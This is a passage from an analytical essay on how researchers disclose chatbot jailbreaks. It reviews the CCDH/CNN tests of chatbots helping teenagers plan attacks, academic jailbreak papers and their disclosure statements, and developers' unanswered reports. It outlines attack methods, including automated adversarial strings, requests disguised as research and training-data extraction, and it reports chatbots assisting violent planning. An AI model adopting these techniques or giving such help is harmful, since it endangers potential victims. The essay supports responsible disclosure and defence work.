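CCDH and CNN might have had reasons not to warn the companies before publishing. A company can block the specific questions it has seen without fixing the wider problem, then announce that the study is out of date. Early notice also gives its lawyers and press office time to prepare, a serious concern for CCDH, which has faced legal and government action. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, told CNN that companies already know about these risks but have not necessarily invested in protecting against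 them. If he is right, the companies had less to learn from a private warning than a software vendor usually does, though they would still have learned which safeguards were failing and on which questions.

### Newer models and disputed methods

Google and OpenAI replied that they had since introduced new models, which, as with the GAO tests, is a reason to test again. In an earlier study, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, CCDH tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Kaun, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for the older model. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 with a new approach to safety, so the introduction of a new model was not enough reassurance on its own.

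Later tests give mixed evidence on whether the products in *Killer Apps* improved. GAO got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2026, but its investigators worked for up to 12 hours, so their success does not mean that four plain questions from a teenager would still have worked. The security firm Mindgard followed up on two of the ten chatbots. In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that guardrails OpenAI had promised for its teenage version of ChatGPT were not working as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Repeating the 720 questions and answers would be the simplest way to find out whether the products improved, but none of these tests did that.

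NewsGuard's audits of false claims come closer to that. NewsGuard repeats them regularly, so a company that releases a new model does not have to wait years for another result. The series can track change over time better than a single investigation, if the false claims in each round are about equally difficult. CCDH could similarly rerun its scenarios on a fixed schedule, adding some new questions each time so that companies could not simply block the old ones.

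Claude had the best result, refusing 68% of the time, but CCDH's researchers doubted whether it would do as well if they tested it again, because Anthropic had recently dropped a longstanding safety pledge, NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings* reported. That doubt is fair, but it applies to the bad results too. Both Claude's refusal rate and Meta AI's 97% assistance rate may have been out of date by March.

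Perplexity disputed the method without explaining why. It had received the questions and answers, so it could have pointed to an unfair question or a response that the researchers had scored wrongly. Without such an example, readers have little to assess in its objection.

OpenAI has said its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. CNN pointed out that its tests were short, yet the safeguards often failed quickly. Vinay Rao, who used to lead work on safeguards at Anthropic, told CNN he would be surprised to get a clear description of how to commit a harmful act after only four questions, and would take it very seriously.

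Real cases can last much longer than these tests. A 16-year-old in Finland spent almost four months researching an attack with ChatGPT before he stabbed three pupils at his school in May 2025, according to court documents that CNN obtained. He made hundreds of queries. A four-question test can show that a chatbot gives harmful help early in a conversation, but a chatbot that passes might still give such help to someone who returns to it every day.

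### Whether a campaign group can test fairly

CCDH is openly an advocacy group. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-funded network for children's online safety, described CCDH's work as researching online harms, holding technology companies accountable, proposing policies and helping governments enforce them. Kaun presented the results of *Killer Apps* to the network in May, along with CCDH's demand that the European Union apply its Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online platforms, to chatbots. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, had warned a conference in April that chatbots were especially dangerous to children. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) reported his speech alongside the "eight out of 10" finding.

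A frightening result helps that campaign more than a reassuring one, which gives CCDH a motive to make chatbots look bad. This motive could affect a study at several points, even if everyone involved is honest.

Testers can first skew the results when they choose the prompts. If they try a hundred questions and build the study from the ones that get bad answers, the published failure rate will overestimate how often chatbots fail on questions of that kind. It is unclear whether CCDH and CNN fixed their questions before they began testing. Even if they did not, this kind of selection would not easily explain why Perplexity helped every time and Claude helped less than a third of the time, since both were given the same questions. The comparison would be unfair mainly if the testers had developed the questions on one product, which would then look worse than the others.

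As a precaution against political bias, CNN and CCDH asked about attacks on both Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, and Ted Cruz, a Republican. The results were similar, which makes it harder to accuse the testers of choosing a target to embarrass one party.

But all 18 scenarios involved violence, so the test could not distinguish good judgment from excessive caution. A chatbot that refused to discuss schools, knives or politicians with anyone would have earned a perfect score, although it would be useless to a pupil looking for a map of a new school. CCDH could have included conversations in which a boy with no sign of violent intent asked for the same map, then reported how often each chatbot refused him.

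Scoring also involves judgment. A senator's office address is public, but it becomes part of a plan in a conversation about making the senator "pay for his crimes." CCDH counted information that could support violent intent, even if a search engine would also have supplied it. This is a defensible way to measure whether a chatbot detects what a user is planning, but like GAO's tests, it does not measure uplift.

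CCDH's bias is easiest to see in how it described the results. In its announcement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH stated that Claude and My AI "consistently refused" to help, but My AI refused in only 54% of responses. CCDH also claimed that safeguards exist and most companies choose not to use them, and offered Claude as proof. Claude's results do show that a commercial product could do much better than most of its competitors. Yet Ahmed said that these requests should have led to "an immediate and total refusal", and Claude still assisted in 31% of responses, so no company had shown that it could meet his standard.

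There is no evidence that CCDH held back its findings until a hearing or a vote, as a campaign group might. Ten weeks is not long to score and check 720 responses, prepare a television and web investigation, and ask ten companies for comment. Suspicion of a delay would be easier to dismiss if CCDH and CNN published the dates when they finished scoring and when they wrote to the companies.

Developers also have an interest in the results, since they want a low failure rate, and OpenAI graded its own product when it reran the requests from GAO's tests. Disqualifying every tester with an interest in the outcome would leave few people with the time and money to test chatbots. It is more useful to ask whether someone who distrusts CCDH can check its work.

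CCDH published its prompts for *Fake Friend*, which helps readers check its results. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group that used child personas to test Character.AI, went further and published full transcripts. It counted 296 instances of grooming and sexual exploitation, treating each response with harmful content as one instance, regardless of length. A skeptical reader can use the transcripts to repeat the count. Publishing full transcripts would be riskier for *Killer Apps*, because they would include advice on weapons and real targets. CCDH could publish the questions and scores but show the answers only to outside researchers.

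Committing to a set of prompts in advance would answer the suspicion that testers kept only the ones that worked. Scientists do this by registering a study's design before they collect data. Chatbot testers can't publish their prompts first, because the companies would see them, but they could deposit a dated, sealed copy with a university and release it with the results.

The scoring should also be independent. Ideally, two people with no stake in the campaign would score each response separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the report would state how often they agreed. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by dpsorg, which covers a later benchmark on radicalization, credits *Killer Apps* with "extensive expert validation and human annotation". This suggests that CCDH took the scoring seriously, but it does not show whether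 the scorers worked for CCDH or knew which chatbot they were judging.

CNN's involvement is a partial safeguard. A newsroom has a reputation to protect and does not need the European Union to change its laws, though it benefits from a striking story. Perhaps the most useful check was that CNN sent every company the full questions and answers, since the companies had a motive to find mistakes in the scoring and could now look for them.

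## Academic jailbreak papers: early notice, late notice and none

CNN sent its results to ten companies on a newsroom's schedule, but academics can usually choose their own dates. Many jailbreak papers include a short ethics or disclosure statement covering whom the researchers told, when, and what they left out of the paper. Disclosure practices vary widely, even among papers that report similar weaknesses in the same companies' models.

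### Two papers from 2023

In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically (Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). They used open models, which anyone can download and inspect, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings often worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard too.

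The researchers told the companies behind the closed chatbots only days before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had contacted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". Zou posted the first version of the paper on Thursday, July 27, so the companies had at most about four days. That was enough time to block the exact strings printed in the paper, but probably not to do much else.

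Zou and colleagues believed they should release the research in full despite the risks. They argued that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. People were already sharing handmade jailbreaks widely, so they thought the paper would add relatively little harm "for the time being". They expected the danger to grow as companies built chatbots into systems that act on their own, and they wanted people to understand the problem before then.

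A 90-day embargo in 2023 would also not have ended with a repaired model. Researchers had tried and failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems, and Zico Kolter, a co-author, told Metz that there was no obvious solution. Matt Fredrikson, another co-author, still held that view in May 2026, when he said that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time", according to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. An embargo might still have helped, because the companies could have used the time to build filters for this kind of text or to reconsider what they connected their chatbots to.

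Metz adds that the researchers held back some of the strings to prevent widespread misuse. This had a limited effect because they also published the method and the code. It protected against misuse by people who could copy a string but not run a program to make new ones.

Two of the same researchers, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, gave much longer notice of a different flaw that year. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), they and their colleagues found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. One answer contained a real email address and phone number.

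Their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. Nasr noticed the odd behavior on July 11, while working on something else. On July 31 the team matched ChatGPT's output to a public dataset and realized it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30, discussed the attack with the company, and published on November 28, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

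In early August, several other people publicly posted about the same behavior without realizing that ChatGPT was reproducing training data. Nasr and colleagues still gave OpenAI the full 90 days, although they could have argued that the flaw was already public and needed no embargo. Outsiders lacked the explanation, from which an attacker would have learned that the strange output was worth searching for personal details.

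OpenAI used the time to block the prompt. When a reporter tried it after publication, ChatGPT refused, according to 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But the researchers warned in their post that blocking a prompt does not fix the underlying problem. The model had still memorized its training data, and a different prompt might extract it.

The nature of the flaws probably explains most of the difference in notice. The extraction attack worked on only one of the commercial models the team tested, and OpenAI could block it easily. The attack also exposed people who might never have used ChatGPT and could do nothing to protect themselves. The automated jailbreaks affected several companies at once and had no known fix. Nasr and Carlini worked for Google, which gave them another reason to follow the usual timetable when reporting a flaw in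 a rival's product.

### ADVERSA and the argument from familiarity

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, did not notify the developers of the models tested in *ADVERSA*. Owiredu-Ashley trained an open model to write attack prompts and used it to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacking model had up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

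In a March 2026 paper, Owiredu-Ashley explains that he or she notified no developers because the tests had identified "no novel technical vulnerability". The successful prompts presented harmful requests as academic or professional work, an approach that earlier papers had described and that is not specific to any one product. Yet Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because publishing them could help attackers more than it would help research. The paper also omits two of the five harmful tasks, though researchers can request both.

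These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker more than the existing literature does, it would help the developer too. Anthropic surely knew that people disguise harmful requests as research, but it may not have known that its model would fully answer one such request on the first attempt, or which wording had worked.

Software developers face a similar situation with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Programmers have known about this kind of flaw for decades, but a researcher who found one on a bank's website would still tell the bank. The comparison is imperfect because the bank can fix the flaw completely, while a model that learns to refuse one prompt may still answer a slightly different one. A single prompt is therefore less useful to a chatbot's developer, but the researcher can report it with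 just an email.

Owiredu-Ashley could more reasonably have argued that the evidence was too thin to report. The study had one conversation for each combination of task and model, and Owiredu-Ashley warns readers not to treat any result as a stable property of a model. A company that receives many reports might learn little from four more jailbreaks. However, the company could run each prompt hundreds of times to find out whether the result was a fluke. An independent researcher without funding might not be able to afford that.

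Withholding a prompt from everyone also leaves it working. The Indian Express reported that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't close the loophole. Owiredu-Ashley had no such motive, but the effect on developers was much the same. The public was also less protected than it might seem, because the paper lists the attack-writing model among its releases, and someone with enough computing power could use that model to write similar prompts.

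Another case suggests that a working demonstration can matter even when a flaw is already public. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) concerns a weakness in how companies protect the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers. A researcher named Green had publicly disclosed the weakness in May 2026 and said that the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. The paper's team later sent the companies full technical details and early findings from public datasets. The team eventually extracted 182 passwords and other credentials from those datasets. All the model companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked for the team. The companies might have been working on a fix since May, but Green's disclosure had evidently not been enough to resolve the problem.

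Working examples also help attackers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published accounts of jailbreaks into runnable programs. Its authors concede that saving people this engineering work may make misuse easier. A published description of a jailbreak is therefore less dangerous than a prompt or program that someone can use immediately.

The argument that a jailbreak is already known is more convincing when its exact text is public. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak whose creator openly takes credit. Its authors decided this was acceptable because jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts and they could not make their argument about the jailbreak's language without quoting it. Owiredu-Ashley could claim only that the general approach was public.

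*Nothing Breaks* (2026), a paper about persuading AI agents to drop an encryption algorithm, has a more useful rule for when to notify developers. It says no notice is needed for behavior that a product's own documentation describes. Before claiming that a named product is exploitable, however, its authors will notify the maintainers and allow time for coordinated disclosure. *ADVERSA* names three models and reports that each produced harmful content, so its author would have had to notify all three companies under this rule.

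Severity is another possible test of whether to report a jailbreak privately. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a framework for measuring how serious a jailbreak of a model's cybersecurity safeguards is. Two of *ADVERSA*'s four jailbreaks produced fake academic abstracts and perhaps did not need a private report. A third produced a script for a cyberattack, and an old trick that still does that seems worth reporting even if many papers have described it.

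A 2025 post on an online forum described a jailbreak that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The researcher tried six harmful requests ten times each on every model, had a language model score the answers from 0 to 4, and published the scores but not the prompts. They also sent all three developers the technical details privately. Readers could see which models did worst but could not check the scores. The post mentions no waiting period or reply, so it is unclear whether the developers had time to act.

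### Disclosure statements from 2025 and 2026

Some later papers come close to the practice in software security. At least six weeks before publishing *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, notified the two companies whose systems it had tested. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute and began working on defenses. The institute left out important details of the algorithm and released no code.

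Papers that use familiar methods do not all follow *ADVERSA*'s reasoning. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested only public attacks, but the researchers still told the developers because the results show which attacks work best on each model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also relies on existing attacks, but its ethics statement does not mention notifying developers. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports attacks on five of the filter models that screen text for chatbots. A blog post had already described an informal version of the attack, so the researchers saw no need for an embargo, but they did notify all five vendors. This is a more careful use of the argument from familiarity, because a private report can still be useful when prior publication has made waiting pointless.

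Some papers claim to follow responsible disclosure without naming a developer that their authors told. *BreakFun* (2025) bases its claim on focusing on the underlying vulnerability and introducing a diagnostic for it. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) also claims to follow responsible disclosure practices, but gives no date. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) makes no such claim, and its authors hope that releasing the method will help others build defenses.

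Telling developers and withholding prompts do not always go together either. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) printed every prompt and attached the source code, after its team had told six developers. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by an Italian group, withheld the prompts and the models' answers and described its template only in outline, but its ethics statement does not mention notifying developers.

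Despite that omission, the group may have told someone. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, the group contacted every company involved before publishing its earlier paper, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), and only Anthropic replied. That information came from a press interview with one of the researchers.

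A single paper can also give different developers very different amounts of notice. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) gave OpenAI about six months' notice, but Meta was told only in the month of publication. For *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers kept an unusually full log of whom they contacted, through which channel, and what response they got.

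The table compares what 11 papers report in their ethics or disclosure statements. The papers were chosen to show the range of practice, so the proportions do not apply to jailbreak research as a whole.

| Paper | Notice | Waiting period | Developers' response | Detail withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, June 2025 | OpenAI, December 2024; Meta, June 2025 | None stated | Authors still awaiting evaluation | Details that would directly help misuse |
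| *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, September 2025 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Test results not shared outside the team |
| *BreakFun*, October 2025 | No developer named | None mentioned | None mentioned | Runnable code and uncensored answers |
| *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, January 2026 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Prompts, answers and full template |
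| *Break Me If You Can*, January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek; no dates | None stated | None stated | No prompts or code withheld |
| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, February 2026 | Companies whose systems the institute tested | At least six weeks | Both reproduced the attack and were working on defenses | Algorithmic details, attack strings and code |
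| Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026 | None | None | None | Exact prompts and two tasks |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, August 2026 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Materials that would help misuse |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, September 2026 | Anthropic, April and May 2026; OpenAI and Google, May 2026 | Open-ended | OpenAI replied within days; Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback; Google did not reply | Findings held back "for now" |
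| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, September 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, LMSYS and Meta; no dates | None stated | None stated | Harmful answers |
| *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, October 2026 | Vendors of all five filters, October 2026 | No embargo | None had replied | None stated |

Six of the 11 papers name or describe the developers their authors notified, but only the UK institute's paper states a minimum period between notice and publication. Without a date, "we disclosed our findings" is as ambiguous as "contacted the developer". Authors have an incentive to use the phrase because it makes a paper look careful, and readers usually can't check it.

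The UK institute also got an unusually good response. A government body can probably reach the right engineers more easily than a graduate student can, so other researchers can't count on getting the same result with six weeks' notice. Some get no answer, as happened to researchers at Ben-Gurion University, and have to decide how long to wait before publishing.

Companies may respond more readily to findings that resemble ordinary security bugs. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), researchers told six platforms that chatbot applications could reveal the hidden instructions their makers had given them. All six acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem medium severity, but the researchers concluded that it remained unresolved.

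### What conferences and ethics boards require

University ethics boards often have little involvement in jailbreak research or its disclosure. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research. Owiredu-Ashley stated that *ADVERSA* needed no IRB review because it tested commercial models and involved no human subjects. This is a natural reading of the requirement, but it leaves out people whom an attacker might harm after reading the paper.

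Several leading computer security conferences have tried to fill this gap by creating research ethics committees or adding ethics rules. They did so partly in response to a controversy over researchers who had experimented on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent.

From 2026, every paper submitted to the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main conferences in the field, must include a "stakeholder-based ethics analysis", according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. Li (2026), in the university lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, explains that authors must consider everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves. They must also describe the possible effects of both the research and its publication, now and in the future.

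The groups affected by a jailbreak paper would include the developer, its customers, potential victims of misuse, and other developers whose models have the same weakness. In its guidelines for the 2025 symposium, USENIX asked authors to look beyond the most obvious stakeholder and encouraged them to read the Menlo Report, a guide to the ethics of computing research. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) works through examples from its authors' laboratory.

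An author who followed these instructions could not dismiss notification just because a method was familiar. The analysis would have to address what might happen to the users of a named product if its developer never heard about the problem. But the instructions do not require the author to notify anyone or to wait before publishing. Most calls for papers at the leading security and privacy conferences have not included specific disclosure requirements.

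Conferences also have limited control over timing, because researchers often post papers online before reviewers see them. A committee that objects to the disclosure can reject the paper, but by then others may have copied the method.

The review process could provide time for an embargo. For the first round of its 2027 symposium, USENIX set a submission deadline of August 25, 2026, and planned to announce decisions on December 3, 100 days later. Researchers who notified developers on the day they submitted and kept the paper offline until the decision could give developers 90 days' notice without delaying conference publication. They would risk losing credit if another team published first. Conferences could reduce that risk by crediting work from its submission date. They could also ask all authors to list whom they told, when, and what reply they received.

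## Reports that developers did not answer

Mindgard, the security firm that followed up on the tests by CCDH and CNN, published a record of this kind in May 2026. Before publishing, it had reported dangerous answers from Claude to Anthropic and from Snapchat's My AI to Snap. Snap replied within a day and rejected the report, while Anthropic, by Mindgard's account, never addressed the findings. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Rich Barton-Cooper, who works in AI safety, had similar trouble in 2025 when they tried to notify developers before publishing.

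### Mindgard's reports to Anthropic and Snap

The day counts below are based on the dates in the timeline in Mindgard's blog post announcing the findings, *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Mindgard discovered the flaws | 0 |
| April 17 | Mindgard emailed the details to Anthropic, received an automated reply and answered it | 69 |
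| April 22 | Mindgard told Anthropic that it intended to publish | 74 |
| April 29 | Mindgard contacted Snap | 81 |
| April 30 | Snap replied | 82 |
| May 6 | Mindgard published | 88 |

Anthropic's automated reply to Mindgard's report began, "It looks like you are writing in about a ban on your account," and linked to an appeals form. Mindgard wrote back the same day, saying that it was following the instructions on Anthropic's disclosure page and asking the company to pass the report to the right team. It had received no further answer when it published 19 days later.

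This account comes only from Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, so a story about a famous developer's weak safeguards also advertises its services. In the post, Mindgard claims to have followed up five times over two weeks, but the timeline lists only two messages after the original report. The timeline may omit some follow-ups, but a firm that accuses another company of mishandling its messages should list them all.

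The post does not include an explanation from Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Claude spiega come costruire esplosivi* also reported that Anthropic had not answered the April 17 report, but its source for both the date and the lack of a reply was Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder. The most likely explanation is a sorting error. An address for user safety probably receives many complaints about banned accounts, and software may have grouped Mindgard's email with them. That would explain the first reply, but not why nobody corrected the mistake after Mindgard pointed it out. Anthropic does answer some outsiders, including GAO and the Italian group behind the adversarial poetry paper.

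Mindgard waited 69 days before its first email, longer than Anthropic's delay. During that time, malicious people could have found the same weakness while Anthropic had no warning from Mindgard. If Mindgard had emailed on February 7 and still published on May 6, Anthropic would have had 88 days, nearly as long as Project Zero gives a software vendor.

Mindgard extended its work after CNN published its results on March 11, and some of the delay may have come from wanting to send one complete report. But it could have reported the February findings at once and added the rest later. The timeline gives no separate date for the My AI finding, which came after CNN's report, so Mindgard may have held it for up to seven weeks before telling Snap. The delay doesn't excuse Anthropic for failing to answer, but it makes it harder for Mindgard to argue that the problem was too urgent for a longer wait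 in April.

Snap's security team concluded that the reported behavior "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability affecting Snapchat's users or infrastructure. Snap also pointed out that users see a warning, before they talk to My AI, that the chatbot may not always avoid harmful responses. It then closed the report as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programs use for reports they do not intend to treat as bugs.

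Mindgard disagreed with the decision but said that Snap's process had worked, because the company had acknowledged the report, reviewed it and given a reason. That is a fair assessment of how Snap communicated. But a notice that a teenager reads before opening a chatbot does not protect the teenager's classmates. Neither Snap nor Anthropic had promised to fix anything, so the result for people whom a user might attack was much the same in both cases.

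### The Ben-Gurion and Barton-Cooper reports

A year earlier, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025), in *Dark LLMs*, described a jailbreak they had built from one posted on Reddit more than seven months before. Many leading models were still vulnerable to the Reddit version, and the researchers' stronger version worked on nearly every model they tried. They contacted several developers directly and through bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope.

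The researchers called the response "underwhelming". They wrote that several companies did not reply and that others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programs and suggested other channels. Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution* gives a slightly different account, in which one major company failed to respond and the others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. The difference matters because a company can redirect a report without judging how serious it is, but calling it non-critical is such a judgment.

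Landymore, in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, and Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is 'Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning'*, both follow the paper's version, so press coverage does not settle which version is right. The headline on Landymore's article adds that the companies "Don't Care", which is more than the evidence supports. Fire and colleagues do not say whether they tried the other channels the companies suggested, or what happened if they did.

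The researchers do not name the companies they contacted or say when they sent their messages, so no company has a specific accusation to answer. They may have been cautious because their jailbreak still worked. But a list of companies and dates would not have helped an attacker, particularly since Abdullahi was already naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as vulnerable.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) at the address its bounty program gives for problems with its models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, his email contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

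Of the three reports, Barton-Cooper's concerned the worst potential harm and went unanswered the longest, for about ten months before he and Gleave published their essay. It is also the hardest to assess from outside, because he describes a single message, mentions no follow-up, and leaves unclear whether he sent the jailbreak or only the screenshots. Without the jailbreak, xAI's engineers might have been unable to reproduce the answers, although they could have asked him how. A researcher with a way to extract weapons instructions might sensibly want to hear from a person before emailing it to a shared inbox.

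Gleave and his co-authors also have a cause to promote, since they want AI companies to improve their reporting systems and eventually support an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Their proposal grew out of their own experience, so it would be odd to disregard that experience because of the proposal, but xAI's account is missing here too.

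### Ways a report can fail

A tester who gets no reply cannot tell whether the company lost the message, ignored it, or fixed the problem without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a worse possibility, that companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability can deter developers from documenting risks. The motive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains xAI's silence. Staying silent would also be a poor legal strategy, since an automated receipt helps prove that the report arrived, and a company that ignored a warning may look worse in court than one that investigated.

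When a report goes to the wrong team, as Mindgard's apparently did, the tester at least knows that the address works and that a person or automated system misread the message. The obvious next step is to try to reach the right team another way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, but a researcher who knows nobody at the company does not have that option.

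An out-of-scope reply can be useful if it directs the tester to a channel where somebody reads the reports. xAI's bounty program excluded model problems and directed reports of them to an email address, but Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and heard nothing. The Ben-Gurion researchers might also have heard nothing if they had followed the companies' suggestions.

Snap's rejection was different because it gave reasons that the tester could dispute. Snap had asked whether an attacker could harm Snapchat's users or systems, a normal question for a software security team, but Mindgard was worried about people outside the conversation. Longpre and colleagues' broader definition of a flaw would cover My AI's answers. A security team might therefore be the wrong group to make the final decision, even when it answers promptly.

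A company can also accept a report and declare the problem solved when it is not. *Anthropic* (2026), posted by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr under the byline "newsbot", describes a researcher who reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". The researcher says that he later tried one of them, called Inception, with the same prompts and found Claude still vulnerable. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his new reports. An automated post repeating one man's complaint is weak evidence, but anyone who has the prompts can easily check the claim. Anthropic also replaces its models often, and an old weakness could return in a new model.

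These cases show that a tester can use the official address or form and still not know whether anyone has read the report. They cannot show how often reports go unanswered, because researchers who get a helpful answer have little reason to complain publicly. The previous section's examples include companies that replied within days or helped to reproduce an attack.

### What a tester owes after silence

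One unanswered email is not enough, because a filter may have caught it and may also catch later emails to the same address. A better second attempt would use a different route, such as the company's security address or its bounty form, even if the form excludes jailbreaks. The tester could also post publicly that a report is waiting, without describing the flaw, in the hope that an employee sees it. The last message should give the publication date. Mindgard told Anthropic on April 22 that it intended to publish, but Mindgard's timeline does not show whether it gave a date.

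Three attempts to reach the developer by different routes over two or three weeks would be enough to show good faith. The tester should record the dates and publish them, as Mindgard did for most of its correspondence, so that the developer can dispute them.

The waiting period should start with the first report. If it started with the first reply, a company could postpone publication forever by never answering. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the first report, and under that rule Mindgard would have published on June 1 instead of May 6. The extra 26 days would have done Mindgard little harm after a delay of ten weeks, and would have given Anthropic time to find the misplaced email.

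A longer wait is harder to justify, because if nobody is working on a fix, the delay only keeps the public uninformed. The tester often can't be sure whether anyone is, but can run the same prompts again shortly before publishing. If the prompts still work as often as before, the developer has probably not fixed the problem. If they fail every time, the developer may have fixed it without telling anyone, and the published account should include that result.

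The tester can also take the report to a coordinator. None of the testers in these three cases mentions doing so, although the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had shown in spring 2025 that it would handle jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers Inception and a second jailbreak, both of which affected several companies' chatbots. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, so the notice ranged from 50 days for the first five companies to 17 days for X.

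CERT/CC, a well-known coordinator, published a statement from only one of the seven companies listed in its notice. That company, DeepSeek, called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six. Yet it also wrote in the notice that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Perhaps some of them replied on condition that CERT/CC not publish their answers. The lack of a published statement does not prove that a company did nothing about the report.

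A coordinator would still have helped in all three cases. It could have told several companies at once about the Ben-Gurion jailbreak, and it would have left a public record of the dates the researchers omitted. It might also have had better contacts at Anthropic and xAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that testers have been able to use the FLARE-AI tool since July 2026 to send a report directly into CERT/CC's process, but that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

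Testers disagree most about how much to publish when attempts to reach a developer fail. In July 2026 Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy published *Cursor 0day*, a post about an unfixed flaw in the AI programming tool Cursor, and argued in its title that full disclosure can become "the only protection left". That argument has some force for software, because programmers who learn of a flaw in a tool can stop using it or change how they use it until the vendor fixes it.

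The argument is much weaker for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. The people in danger are not the chatbot's users and cannot protect themselves by reading the prompt. Publishing the prompt might embarrass the developer into acting within hours, but attackers could copy it in the meantime and try it on other companies' models afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who strongly criticize companies for silencing testers, agree that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly before a fix. They would let non-disclosure agreements continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

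A tester who has waited and heard nothing can fairly name the product and version, say what kind of harm the answers could cause and how often the jailbreak worked, and publish the record of attempts to contact the developer. That is enough for customers, journalists and legislators to put pressure on the company. Snap gave up any claim to a longer embargo when it closed Mindgard's report, because it was no longer asking for time to make a fix. The prompt should still stay private for as long as it works, even when the developer has behaved badly, because withholding it is meant to protect the people its answers could harm rather than the developer.

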